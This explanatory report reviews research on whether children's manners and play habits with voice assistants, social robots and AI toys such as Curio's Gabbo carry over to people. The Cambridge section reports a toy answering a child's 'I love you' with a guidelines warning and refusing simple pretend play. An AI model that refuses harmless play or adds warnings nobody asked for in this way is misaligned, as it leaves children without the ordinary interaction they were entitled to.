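This supports Hiniker's conclusion that children keep track of what they are talking to. A child who speaks differently to Alexa than to people is less likely to mix them up. But Cohn's team measured pitch and length, not manners, and a child could use a special voice for Alexa and still carry the habit of interrupting over to people. The difference in speech may also shrink as the machines improve. If children raise their voices because Alexa mishears them, they will have less reason to do so with a toy that understands them the first time.

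### Do adults become ruder?

Adults have been giving orders to digital assistants for years, so any loss of manners should be visible in them too. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. According to Brigham Young University, where Gaskin teaches, they had expected the way people treat assistants to affect how they treat other people. They found little reason to worry that adults were becoming ruder, and Gaskin concluded that adults need not say "please" to an assistant.

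This finding is mildly reassuring about adults, who learned manners before they used Siri. The study can't show whether a four-year-old, who is still learning manners from everything around her, would also learn them from the device.

A later experiment, reported in *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), did find an effect on adults. The researchers asked Americans with supervisory jobs to write a public statement with ChatGPT for a toy company whose product had made children ill. They randomly assigned participants to praise the chatbot's work, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral. Each participant then answered an email from an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to run a critical test on a newly released product. Among the 151 replies analysed, raters scored those from people who had blamed ChatGPT as more hostile than those from people who had praised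 it (2.08 against 1.21) and as expressing more disappointment (2.78 against 1.61).

The reported difference is between participants who blamed the chatbot and those who praised it, so it is unclear whether shaming it made people harsher or praising it made them kinder. The effect may also be a passing mood that fades within hours. And the two tasks were very similar, since both involved responding to somebody's disappointing work.

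The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because ordinary users rarely talk to AI the way those participants were told to. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 conversations by the user's tone. Of these, 81.5% were blunt, meaning terse commands with no softening words, while 5.6% were polite and 0.9% were rude. A child who says "Alexa, set a timer" is practising bluntness, which is a much less serious habit to carry over than contempt. Bluntness could still cause trouble at the dinner table, but parents already correct it routinely.

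### Rewarding children for saying "please"

Device makers responded to parents' complaints by adding features that reward politeness. In 2018, Amazon added an optional "Magic Word" function to Alexa and Google Home began offering "Pretty Please", according to Nautilus' *Don't Worry If Your Kids Aren't Polite to Alexa* (2022). Amazon's Echo Dot Kids speaker responds to a "please" with something like "thanks for asking so nicely", but it still carries out the request if the child forgets to say it.

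Praising politeness is probably better than scolding rudeness. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes a study by Bonfert and others in which a voice assistant's gracious corrections made users more polite, but users who felt morally judged could become resistant. It also describes an experiment by Lazebnik and others in which 1,684 people became less polite to an AI over the course of a session. A reward for saying "please" would have to counteract that decline.

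All of this concerns politeness to the machine, but a parent who switches on "Magic Word" wants her child to be polite to people. If the habits children learn with Alexa stay mostly with Alexa, saying "please" to it does little good and ordering it about does little harm. Rudeness might spread more easily than courtesy, or the reverse, but the bungo experiment didn't test whether either spreads to people. To find out whether the feature works, researchers could switch it on in a random half of a group of homes and, some months later, watch how the children ask an adult for something.

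Jordan Shapiro, who wrote a book on raising children in a connected world, opposes the idea for a different reason. He told Nautilus that he doesn't want his children to think "they have to say 'please' to a surveillance system". He sees voice assistants as another form of media, like television, which people don't expect to teach manners, and he thinks children can tell a person from a device. His point about data collection holds whether or not the habit of saying "please" carries over to people, because a device that thanks a child for her courtesy gives the impression that courtesy matters to it.

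Hiniker and colleagues propose a more promising use of such devices. Children enjoyed sharing the word "bungo" with their parents, so a device could introduce a useful routine, such as naming a feeling or pausing before answering in anger, for the family to take up. The parent would then do most of the teaching, and the child would already be using the habit with people.

### Robots as examples to copy

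Children also learn by watching, and some researchers have asked whether they copy robots as they might copy other children. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* (2021), the University of Amsterdam team had 61 children aged 8 to 10 take turns with a robot in a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, both could give away stickers. Some children saw the robot give generously, and others saw it give little.

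Children with the generous robot gave away more stickers. They were more likely to give any stickers at all only in the first round. The robot's effect on how many they gave was clearest in the last round. The generous robot also led children to think that more of their peers shared things. This belief could plausibly help the habit carry over to people, because children who think that everyone shares may share more when no robot is present.

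The children gave their stickers during the game with the robot, so the study doesn't show whether they were more generous at school the next day. It also had no group without a robot, so the difference may come from the generous robot encouraging children to give or from the stingy one discouraging them. CORDIS's *Future friends?*, a summary of the Amsterdam project by the European Commission's research service, presents this as evidence that robots can serve as social role models, but the result is better evidence that children adjust to the company they are in.

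Younger children may respond merely to a robot's presence. Li, Liu and Pang (2025), in *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior*, counted the stickers that three- and five-year-olds shared while a person, a robot or nobody watched. Three-year-olds shared an average of 3.59 in front of the robot and 3.11 in front of a person, but only 1.59 when nobody watched. Five-year-olds shared about as many in front of the robot (3.11) as they did unobserved (3.30). Individual children varied a lot, so small gaps mean little. The three-year-olds' result is still relevant because they are close in age to the children who now receive AI toys. They seem to have shared more in front of the robot much as they did in front of a person, which is different from learning a habit from it.

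Robots can also lead children into mistakes. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated a 1950s experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but actors who spoke first sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, and many participants went along with it. Vollmer's team replaced the actors with three small Nao robots, which all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds.

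Twenty adults who sat with the robots did no worse than adults who worked alone, although other adults who sat with human actors did worse. Among children aged seven to nine, the 22 who sat with the robots made more mistakes than the 21 who worked alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. If the robots had only distracted the children, they would have made more mistakes in the other rounds too.

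The children may have been deferring to the adult as much as to the robots. The experimenter made eye contact with each robot while explaining the task and used its name, which suggested that its opinion counted. Vollmer and colleagues accept this but argue that robots in the real world will also have owners, who may exert pressure through them. The study had no comparison group of children who sat with other children, because seven-year-olds are hard to train as actors, so it does not show whether robots sway children more or less than classmates do.

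A talking toy at home also has less influence than a group of robots in one respect, because most children have a parent who can disagree with it. In Asch's research, people conformed much less when one person broke with the group. And a child who repeats a wrong answer in front of three robots may not believe it, let alone repeat it to a friend the next day.

### What makes a habit spread

Similarity between the two settings seems to matter most. Children readily used "bungo" with a second character that behaved much like the first. The supervisors who had blamed a chatbot for poor work were later harsher about a person's poor work than those who had praised the chatbot. A child who learns to interrupt a talking toy is more likely to interrupt someone reading her a story than someone bandaging her knee.

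Conversational companions are more like people than Alexa is, so habits learned with them may carry over to people more easily. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) links carry-over to how far users see a mind in the machine, though the evidence it cites on children includes the bungo study, in which most children treated the word as a joke with their parents. People may also be more polite to a more humanlike machine. *No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment in which 25 people were more polite to ChatGPT, and thought it more conscious, when they spoke to it than when they typed. If children respond the same way, a toy with a convincing voice would give them more practice in courtesy than a smart speaker does. The toy's own behaviour, including its acceptance of any tone, would also matter more.

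Children tried the word they had learned from the machine mostly on the person they knew best. Hiniker and colleagues suggest that children feel safe trying out the wrong kind of talk with someone they are attached to, in Bowlby's sense. Parents will therefore probably see carry-over before teachers do. They are also likely to overestimate it, because a child who shouts "Stop!" at her mother as she would at Alexa may be polite at school.

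How often a child practises probably matters as well, but none of these experiments varied it. Most of the Dutch children soon stopped using Cozmo regularly, so they had little time to form habits with it. A voice assistant that the whole family uses every day for years gives a child far more practice, even if the child never grows fond of it.

Studies of children with language models so far provide little evidence on whether habits learned with a machine carry over to people. The studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed were mostly short and recorded how children treated the chatbot, not how they treated people afterwards. Children of all ages thanked chatbots and said "please" to them. Deliberate abuse appeared in only one study, in which some adolescents insulted or manipulated a chatbot to provoke a reaction or to feel in control. The review can't show whether a child who is polite to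 a new chatbot in front of a researcher will still be polite to it after a year of having it in her bedroom.

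## Do talking toys change how children play, alone and together?

Children mostly use talking toys for play, so if the toys change them, the change may show first in how they play. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and the University of Washington have watched children play with AI toys already on sale, and in both studies the toys often failed as playmates. But the two teams observed only 22 children in total, all with toys from one company, Curio.

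### Why play matters

In pretend play, a child treats an object, a person or a situation as something else, such as a block as a telephone. Simple versions appear at around 18 months, according to Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*. During the preschool years, children begin to take on roles and then to coordinate them with other players' roles. For example, three children who turn a cardboard box into an animal hospital must agree on who is the vet, what is wrong with the rabbit and whether it gets better.

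Oh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 34 studies and found that pretend play is associated with social competence. This doesn't prove that pretend play makes children socially skilled, because socially skilled children probably also get more invitations to join in. Oh's team also cite Lillard and colleagues, who doubted that the evidence showed pretend play in general to cause broad developmental gains. The evidence is stronger for particular kinds of play. In one controlled experiment, dramatic pretend games improved four-year-olds' control of their emotions.

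Researchers found that children's social competence was more strongly linked to how complex their play was than to how much they played. Play time alone is therefore a poor measure of a toy's effect. A talking bear might make a child's games simpler without taking time away from other play, or it might give her an idea that makes them richer. Adults can also enrich play by joining in or offering ideas, but Oh and colleagues argue that they should let the children invent and lead the game, and the same standard suits toys.

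Playing with other children also means dealing with what the other child wants. Shah and Murphy-Reuter draw on an argument from Dana Suskind's book *Human Raised* that disagreement, frustration and misunderstanding help children learn to see another point of view and repair a relationship. An opinion article in Common Dreams gives the example of a quarrel over a ball, in which children practice sharing, taking turns and negotiating, and objects that makers design AI toys to smooth over conflict. The argument is plausible, but it is based on what researchers know about children's interactions with people, and neither article reports a test with toys.

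### What the child no longer has to invent

Some children keep up the same pretence for months with an imaginary companion, which may be an invisible friend or a toy such as a stuffed rabbit. The child decides what the companion wants, when it sulks and how the two of them make up after a quarrel. These children generally know the companion is pretend, and they enjoy its company anyway.

Imaginary companions show how much of a relationship a child can supply alone. Affection for an AI toy should therefore be interpreted with care, since a child who hugs a talking bear might have hugged a silent one. To speak for a silent toy, though, she has to think about what someone else would want and say, and she can change the answer whenever the game needs it. An AI toy leaves her less to do, because a company has already chosen the personality and a language model produces the replies. Jason Yip,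 one of the Washington researchers, says in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that children have always brought their imagination to toys, but the toy now brings its own "imitation of imagination".

Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". Kahn's team measured something close to this share in the preschool study, where children animated a stuffed dog about ten times as often as the robot dog Aibo. But Aibo couldn't talk, and the children had only just met it. They might have made up stories about it once they knew what it could do.

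A talking toy could also let the child do more of the inventing. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave 76 children aged 7 to 9 a program called ToyTalk. Over two weeks of lessons at five elementary schools, the children uploaded pictures of their own toys and answered questions about them, such as what a toy's job was. They also chose the toy's personality, its voice and the rules it should follow. A language model then spoke as that toy on a screen.

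The children mostly designed kind characters with helpful roles and rules about how to treat people. But a language model fills in whatever the child leaves out and may not follow what the child has specified, whereas a child with an imaginary rabbit never has to correct it about who it is. When a character behaved unexpectedly, children typically corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. Some of the mistakes may have been deliberate, because teachers could insert factual errors into the replies as part of the lesson. Xiao and colleagues therefore provide better evidence of how children test a talking character than of how they would play with one at home.

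The most imaginative children may not be the fondest of talking toys. Pretending that a toy has feelings is different from believing it does, and the children in Rachel Severson's Pleo experiment told the two apart. A child who loves to pretend may be perfectly happy with a stuffed dog, and may even find an AI toy a nuisance if it keeps contradicting her game.

Children who find pretend play hard may have the most to gain from talking toys. Oh and colleagues note that some children need help thinking of ideas, while others invent readily but struggle to join a game with their peers. They cite work suggesting that a voice agent could help shy or socially anxious children take part. But an anxious child might play with the machine instead of with other children, which would fit the finding that adolescents with weaker friendships tended to prefer the warmer chatbot. Neither the Cambridge nor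 the Washington team observed enough children to compare more and less imaginative ones.

### Fourteen children and a soft toy called Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, who led the Cambridge study, had little earlier work to build on. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases for studies of toys that use generative AI to produce new text or speech for children aged five and under. Of 346 results, only seven qualified, and they contained little or no evidence on development. According to *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026), all seven were published between 2019 and 2022, so they predate the spread of toys with modern language models.

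Goodacre and Gibson's report from their year-long project, AI in the Early Years, came out on 13 March 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes their methods. They surveyed early years educators, then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. In spring 2025, they also filmed 14 children aged three to five playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at London children's centres. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. The team concentrated on areas with high levels of disadvantage.

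The children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it that they loved it, and one proposed a game of hide-and-seek. When a five-year-old said "I love you", the toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." Curio had presumably limited what the toy could say about love, and the child received a warning worded for adults. Gibson suggests in Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026) that the makers may have overcompensated. She wouldn't have the toy say that it loves the child, but she thinks it could call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug, though researchers would first have to try this with families.

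A warmer reply has its own risks. Goodacre says that such toys often affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship means. She also accepts that the hugs and kisses may simply come from children's vivid imaginations, a serious possibility because three-year-olds also kiss teddy bears that don't talk. The films show affection, or at most closeness, but they can't establish whether any child was attached to Gabbo in Bowlby's sense, because a child playing happily near a parent has no reason to turn to a toy for safety.

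The most troubling exchange concerned sadness, and accounts of it differ. According to the University of Cambridge, a three-year-old said "I'm sad", but the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked for a new topic. Dezeen adds that the toy had heard "you're sad". WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* (2026) reports that a parent said "You're sad" to the child, and the toy answered as if the parent had been talking to it. In the Cambridge account, the toy dismissed a child who was confiding in it, while in WIRED's it interrupted a parent who was already attending to the child. These may be two separate incidents.

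Goodacre fears that young children will tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and will get comfort from neither. The harm she describes would come when a child confides in the toy alone, perhaps in a bedroom at night. The team's method could not capture that because a parent was there to help during filming.

Gabbo was also a poor partner in make-believe. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When other children asked it to hold a cushion or pretend to be asleep, it said it couldn't.

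Gabbo's replies were true, which is a problem for anyone who wants such toys to be honest about being machines. A child who tells a toy to go to sleep is pretending, not asking whether it sleeps. To play well, a toy would have to recognise when a child is pretending and join in, but tell her the truth when she sincerely wants to know what it is. Adults who play with young children make this distinction all the time, usually by tone of voice.

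One long pretend game did work, a rocket countdown in which a child and the toy took turns. Goodacre told WIRED that the toy had started this game, while children had started the ones that failed. Children playing together negotiate what happens next and sometimes argue about it, and she wonders whether a game with the toy works only when the toy decides. One countdown isn't enough evidence to tell. If the pattern held, though, the child would be following the toy's story, and the toy would fail the test that Oh and colleagues set for adults. Curio told WIRED that it welcomes independent research and is still improving how its toys handle conversation and imaginative play.

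*A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the filmed sessions, reports that the children also wanted to include other people in their play, but the toy struggled with this and with pretending. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. Its microphone did not pick up speech while it was talking, which disrupted the rhythm of a counting game. Goodacre told WIRED that it was "virtually impossible" for a child to bring a parent into three-way turns. Some children didn't mind the interruptions and carried on, but several grew visibly frustrated when the toy didn't seem to be listening.

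Better microphones and language models may well fix the mishearing. They won't by themselves make the toy work well for a family, because companies have built chatbots and the first AI toys to talk with one person at a time. Toy makers would still have to decide whether the toy should hold one child's attention or help her play with others in the room.

### Do the toys help with language?

Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought that AI toys could help children develop communication skills. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on the study's survey, focus groups and workshop, found that people who work with young children could imagine the toys helping with language and communication but thought it inappropriate for them to act as friends. These practitioners also worried that only families who could afford the toys would benefit.

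Some summaries present these expected benefits as if they were results. *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the Childhood Trust, the charity that commissioned the work, lists support for language and communication among the findings. But a film of a play session can't show that a child's vocabulary grew. Researchers would need to test children before and after some weeks with the toy, and compare them with similar children who didn't have one.

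Some evidence from other kinds of AI is more encouraging. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* (2025) reports early studies in which children who talked with an AI about a story learned more words and understood more than those who only listened. In some cases they gained about as much as they did from talking with a person. Listening passively is a weak comparison, however, and a program that asks questions about a story has a much easier task than a toy in open conversation. One parent in the Cambridge study feared the reverse of a benefit, that months with Gabbo would change the way her child spoke. *(The account does not record which habits the parent had in mind.)*

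Goodacre and Gibson deliberately kept the study small so they could watch the play closely. By observing 14 children, they showed that a toy on sale for young children can respond with something like a legal notice when a child says they love it, but the sample was too small to show how often this happens. They also had no comparison group playing with an ordinary soft toy, so they could not tell whether Gabbo made children's play poorer than it would otherwise have been.

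### Eight older children in Seattle

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 in two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025. Small groups of children and adults played with one of three Curio toys (Gabbo, Grem or Grok). The children then finished comic strips about things that might go wrong with a toy. All eight belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group of children who help the university's researchers design technology.

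At first the children treated the toys much like new classmates, asking for their names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed with excitement and one of them, Ivy, hugged it. She was later disappointed that a toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. Elias tickled a toy's toes and wished it had laughed.

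The conversations soon began to break down. A child had to say "go to sleep" to end one, and when Elias tried "go to bed" the toy kept offering new activities. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, the toy told them to use Curio's phone app, which two children called advertising. Nina asked for a story and then told the toy to continue, but it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today.

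Before giving up, the children repeated themselves, spoke louder, moved from polite requests to commands, and shook the toys. Elias and Owen tried telling theirs that it was under arrest. When that failed too, they gave in to its way of playing and asked it for a joke, which led to a brief moment of shared fun.

Other exchanges turned hostile. Children set the toys harder and harder sums, and one cheered when a toy couldn't answer. Another, Logan, found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Some called the toys ugly or dumb, and Ivy joked about throwing one in the ocean. Joon said several times that he wanted to kill Grok. The toy misheard this as "killing rocks" and kept cheerfully trying to play.

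Dangol and colleagues think the toys encouraged this by apologising, paying compliments and never objecting, which taught the children that cruelty had no consequences, so they went further. This fits the earlier experiment in which children blocked a robot's path less often when it acted furious. But the team did not test a toy that objected, so they can't separate the effect of the toys' good humour from other causes. The breakdowns had already annoyed the children, and Joon said he was punishing Grok because it did not listen. The children were also in groups, where one child's insults can encourage another's. And KidsTeam members are used to adults who want to hear what is wrong with a gadget.

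Children also mistreat ordinary toys. Dangol and colleagues cite research showing that breaking toys, testing rules and pretending to be violent are a normal part of how children explore limits. People don't usually worry when a girl shuts her doll in prison. But an AI toy answers, so a child who insults it sees it apparently accept the insult. Two sessions with the toys could not show whether that teaches the child anything about insulting a friend.

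In the comics, the children seemed comfortable expecting the same toy to apologise like a friend and to be fairly priced like something from a shop. When a toy in one story repeated a child's secret to the family, Elias drew himself throwing it in the trash, while Ivy wanted it to apologise and decided to tell it no more secrets. When a toy told the same story differently the second time, Joon drew it in the ocean and complained that it was overpriced, while Ivy kept prompting it until it got the story right. In another strip, a toy forgot a child's friends and asked for $4.99 a month to extend its memory, and Sofia haggled over the price.

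The Cambridge children were mostly affectionate and the Washington children more combative, but this doesn't show that children become more hostile to the toys with age. The younger Cambridge children played beside a parent at a children's centre, while the older Washington children played in a group that regularly evaluates technology. Neither team followed the children over time, so it isn't known whether an eight-year-old who insulted Grok in October later settled into a routine with it or stopped playing with it.

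### A robot as a partner, and as a third player

*Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age* reports on 147 children aged 5 to 12 who each played an ultimatum game with a robot and with another child. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share something and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The players swapped roles over repeated rounds, so a child who received a stingy offer could make one in return. The children returned fair and unfair treatment from the robot much as they did from the other child.

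This makes it less likely that children set aside their sense of fairness when the partner is a machine. Unlike the AI toys, the game had rules that fixed whose turn it was, didn't require anyone to understand speech, and let a player say no. In the quarrel over the ball, too, each party wanted something and could refuse. A toy that agrees with everything gives a child nothing to reciprocate. But the game shows only how children treat a robot once they are playing with it, not whether they would choose a robot over a friend or learn as much about fairness from the robot.

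Children can also play with a machine together, as they do with a ball. The Japanese pupils who shared a classroom with Robovie made a noticeboard about its character, and several of the Toronto families still brought out Luka for a younger brother or sister. In Washington, when Logan said that his group knew three things about their toy, Ivy corrected him and said they knew four, adding that it did not know Taylor Swift. Children who quiz a toy, compare what they find and laugh at its answers are playing with one another.

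How well toys support shared play depends on their design. Oh and colleagues describe an observational study of 32 children aged three to seven, in which toys with sound and visual effects helped children agree on shared pretend scenes but sometimes made their conflicts worse. A talking toy can take over the story more easily than sound effects, which leave it to the children, and it may have trouble following several speakers. In Washington, Owen put two Curio toys side by side to see whether they would talk to each other. The toys registered each other's existence but couldn't hold a conversation.

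Oh and colleagues interviewed ten American parents of children aged 4 to 15 about AI in pretend play. The parents imagined that an AI could take a role no one else was free to play, or help a tired adult join in. They also feared that a responsive character would direct the game, weaken the child's imagination and reduce her time with people. They were responding to a description and two storyboards, so their views are predictions. StoryBuddy, a program the team describes, illustrates why both the hopes and the fears could come true. Parents use it to create interactive stories with an AI, which they can read with their child or let the child use more independently.

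For older children, the concern is more about losing friends than losing make-believe. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which some teenagers' playful or creative use of companion chatbots grew into overuse and what its researchers called strong attachment. Those researchers used the word more loosely than Bowlby did. Oh and colleagues warn against applying the finding directly to younger children. The study also doesn't show that chatbots replaced friends. Lonely teenagers may turn to chatbots because they already have few friends, and to find out, researchers would need to know about their friendships before they started using one.

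### Displacement, or something to share?

Common Sense Media argues that a companion that is always available and agreeable can make real relationships seem difficult by comparison. On this view, a child could lose interest in other children even if she can still play with them. In *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, Rosalsky (2026) reports a similar concern from a child-development expert who sees promise in the technology but fears it will crowd out human relationships.

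Researchers have watched these toys interrupt children, mishear them and fail to join in pretend play, and children complained about the toys. A five-year-old who has just seen Gabbo fail to accept an imaginary present has a good reason to offer it to her mother instead. These faults may therefore limit how much the toys displace play with people, and fixing them could increase that displacement. R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG told WIRED that toys talking about unsuitable subjects is a fixable problem, but that she sees a different problem when the technology becomes good enough to pose as a best friend.

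There is little evidence that talking toys displace play with other children. Oh and colleagues cite research in which toddlers who spent more time with screens played less with other children. That research didn't study talking toys, and toddlers who have nobody to play with may watch more television as a result. Filming children for an afternoon can't show whether time with a toy replaces time they would otherwise have spent in the park.

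In the Cambridge films, three- to five-year-olds tried to bring other people into their games with the toy. This weakens the idea that young children prefer the machine to people. It also means that a badly designed toy can interfere with play that was about to become social. Goodacre and Gibson advise parents to keep AI toys in shared family rooms and to play with them alongside the child. They have also proposed limits on how far a toy may claim to be a friend.

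Even a toy's small instructions can affect what children do. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe an AI toy, Gremmy, that two children had tucked into a doll's bed. When it ran low on power, it told a five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house by himself. They suggest that at such moments a toy should send the child to a trusted adult.

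## Has anyone shown that these bonds change development?

Nobody has yet shown that these bonds change development. To do so, researchers would have to measure a child's bond with a companion and something about the child away from it, such as her vocabulary or friendships, and compare her with similar children who had no companion. Most of the long studies measured only the bond. The Amsterdam team spent eight weeks asking children how much they played with their Cozmo robots and what they thought of them, and the school experiment with Hero and the interviews about Luka were also about children's feelings for the robot.

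A few teams also measured a skill. But a robot can teach a child words without any bond, just as flash cards can, so a bigger vocabulary doesn't show that the bond had any effect.

### Learning words from Green

*A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) comes closest, because it measured both children's bond with a robot and their language learning. It followed 17 children aged four to six at two Boston-area preschools. Over about two months, each child had eight sessions of 10 to 15 minutes with a furry robot called Green. Green chatted briefly, told a short story while the characters moved on a tablet, and invited the child to tell one back. A person operated the robot, though it seemed to act by itself.

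Green's stories contained 24 words that the researchers wanted to teach, such as "massive" and "plunge". Before and after the eight sessions, the children heard each word and pointed to one of four pictures. Their average score rose from 13.4 to 18.9 out of 24; guessing would give about six.

Every child in the study played with Green, so some of the gain may have come from preschool, from growing older, or from the first test, which the researchers admit may have taught a few of the words. The second half of the study had a better comparison, because Green matched its stories to some children's language level but not others'. Children who heard matched stories gained 6.9 words on average and the others gained 2.5, but the unmatched group had only five children.

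To measure rapport, the researchers compared how the child and the robot used small words like "the" and "but", since people who get on well tend to use them in similar ways. Children who matched the robot's style more closely also borrowed more of its phrases for their own stories, but they did not score reliably higher on the vocabulary test. Children who borrowed more phrases did tend to score higher. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal treat this as a sign that rapport may help children learn, but the result missed the strict threshold they had set to allow for testing many links at once, so the link between bond and learning remains a reasonable guess. Asking the children would not have helped much, because 87.5% of them said the robot was their friend, leaving few others to compare them with.

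### Reading partners at home

Minnie is a robot that listens to children read. *Reading socially* (Michaelis and Mutlu, 2018) compared the experiences of 24 children aged 10 to 12 who did reading activities at home. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where both researchers worked, says that after two weeks children were keener on books and "more attached to the robot", a looser use of "attached" than Bowlby's. Michaelis recalled that after one session the children thought it was nice to have someone to read with. Two weeks later they were calling Minnie funny, silly and afraid, and looking forward to seeing it when they got home. *Social Reading*, by the same researchers, reports from interviews with 12 children that their sense of companionship and their interest lasted the two weeks.

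These findings are about how much children enjoyed reading, and the researchers did not show that the children read any better. Two weeks is also a poor test of lasting interest, since the Dutch children's interest in Cozmo mostly lasted that long too. Popular Science pointed out that 24 readers were too few to generalise from. *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement* (2022) later examined what keeps children using a home reading robot, which is again more about the robot than the child.

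### A month with autistic children

The strongest evidence that a home robot can change how children behave with people comes from a study of autism. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, put an early prototype of the family robot Jibo in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for 30 days. For half an hour a day, the robot ran games with the child and a caregiver. In one game, the child built a rocket on a touch screen while the adult looked away, and then had to explain how to build the same rocket. The robot made eye contact with the child, looked at the screen, and then looked at the adult, to encourage the child to follow its gaze.

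The team was interested in joint attention, the ability to share a focus with someone else, for example by following their gaze. A researcher tested it while playing with the child, without the robot. Nine children had usable scores from all four tests.

| When the researcher tested the child | Average joint attention score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| First day with the robot | 15.7 |
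| Last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after the robot left | 18.2 |

The children's scores rose by a statistically significant amount during the month with the robot, but not during the month before. This comparison makes it less likely that ordinary growth or the children's other therapies, which stayed the same throughout, caused the gain. But a month later about half the gain had disappeared, and scores were no longer significantly above their first-day level. The gain also looks slightly larger because scores dipped before the robot arrived. It is 5.2 points measured from the first day and 4.0 measured from a month earlier.

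Caregivers saw an improvement too. Their average rating of the child's eye contact with other people rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5, but they knew the child was having the treatment and were taking part in it.

Scassellati and colleagues accept that their study can't isolate the robot's contribution. A month of daily games with an attentive parent might help an autistic child even without a robot. They cite earlier work in which autistic children were more sociable towards an adult when the third party was a robot than when it was another adult or a tablet game. But they call their own study an open-label pilot, meaning that everyone knew who was getting the treatment, and ask for randomised trials with control groups.

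The researchers also did not measure whether the children grew fond of the robot. It could have helped without any such bond, by keeping the child and parent playing together. Because the robot was meant to turn the child towards a parent, the result is a poor guide to the effects of a toy that a four-year-old talks to alone in her bedroom. If anything, the study suggests that a machine helps a child's social skills most when it helps the child interact with another person.

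### Nothing comparable for AI toys

Research on companions that run on language models is at an even earlier stage. *ELLA* (2026) tested such a robot for eight days in a small number of homes to help young children with language. The children's vocabulary improved, but the study had no comparison group. The review *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026) describes a ten-day field trial of Culture Link, a family storytelling system. It also warns against confusing opinions with outcomes. In one study of self-directed learning, researchers asked parents about their children's readiness to learn alone but did not show that any child became readier.

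The studies of AI toys were short too, as the researchers acknowledge. The Cambridge team filmed play sessions. Dangol and colleagues write that their two sessions could not capture how children's expectations of a toy, and the way they play with it, may change as they get used to it. Xiao and colleagues studied children for two weeks, but in a structured workshop with an on-screen character, which a child cannot hug or carry around.

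Jayathilake and Ma found that only 20% of the chatbot studies they reviewed included children in Piaget's preoperational stage, roughly ages two to seven. They also report that no current study has examined whether being cruel to a chatbot without consequences affects how a child treats people. Shah and Murphy-Reuter want funders to pay for research that follows children over time. They point out that experimenters have already begun testing whether young children trust an AI or a person more, so there is no technical obstacle to starting.

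Teenagers are the heaviest users of chatbots as company. ASU's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 42% had used chatbots for purposes related to friendship and 19% for romance. Ha, a researcher at Arizona State University, argues that teenagers' moments of connection are "little building blocks" of later relationships and that they need them to learn the skills those relationships require. The argument is sensible, but showing that chatbots cause this harm would require following teenagers for years, and most existing studies question them only once.

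### Which came first, the toy or the loneliness?

A survey that questions people only once cannot rule out reverse causation. Companions may make children lonely, or lonely children may seek out companions, and the survey would give the same result in either case.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children are lonely. Their parents are more likely to buy them a talking toy, so 30% of the lonely children have one, compared with 10% of the rest. That makes 60 owners who are lonely and 80 who are not. Suppose also that the toy has no effect on loneliness. A researcher who surveys all 1,000 children will still find that 43% of those with the toy are lonely, compared with 16% of those without it. The difference would easily pass a test of statistical significance, even though the toy did not cause it. A researcher would also find a link between talking toys and slow speech if parents were more likely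 to buy the toys for children who were already slow to speak.

This worry applies to Kim and colleagues' finding that more anxious adolescents preferred the warmer chatbot. It also applies to *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a one-off survey in which adolescents who had suffered more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. It seems much more likely that parents' abuse leads a child to depend on a chatbot than that the dependence leads to abuse, but anxiety and dependence could easily cause each other. Surveying people who have had a companion for years doesn't solve the problem. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that a one-off comparison is not a study over time, however long the participants have used the product.

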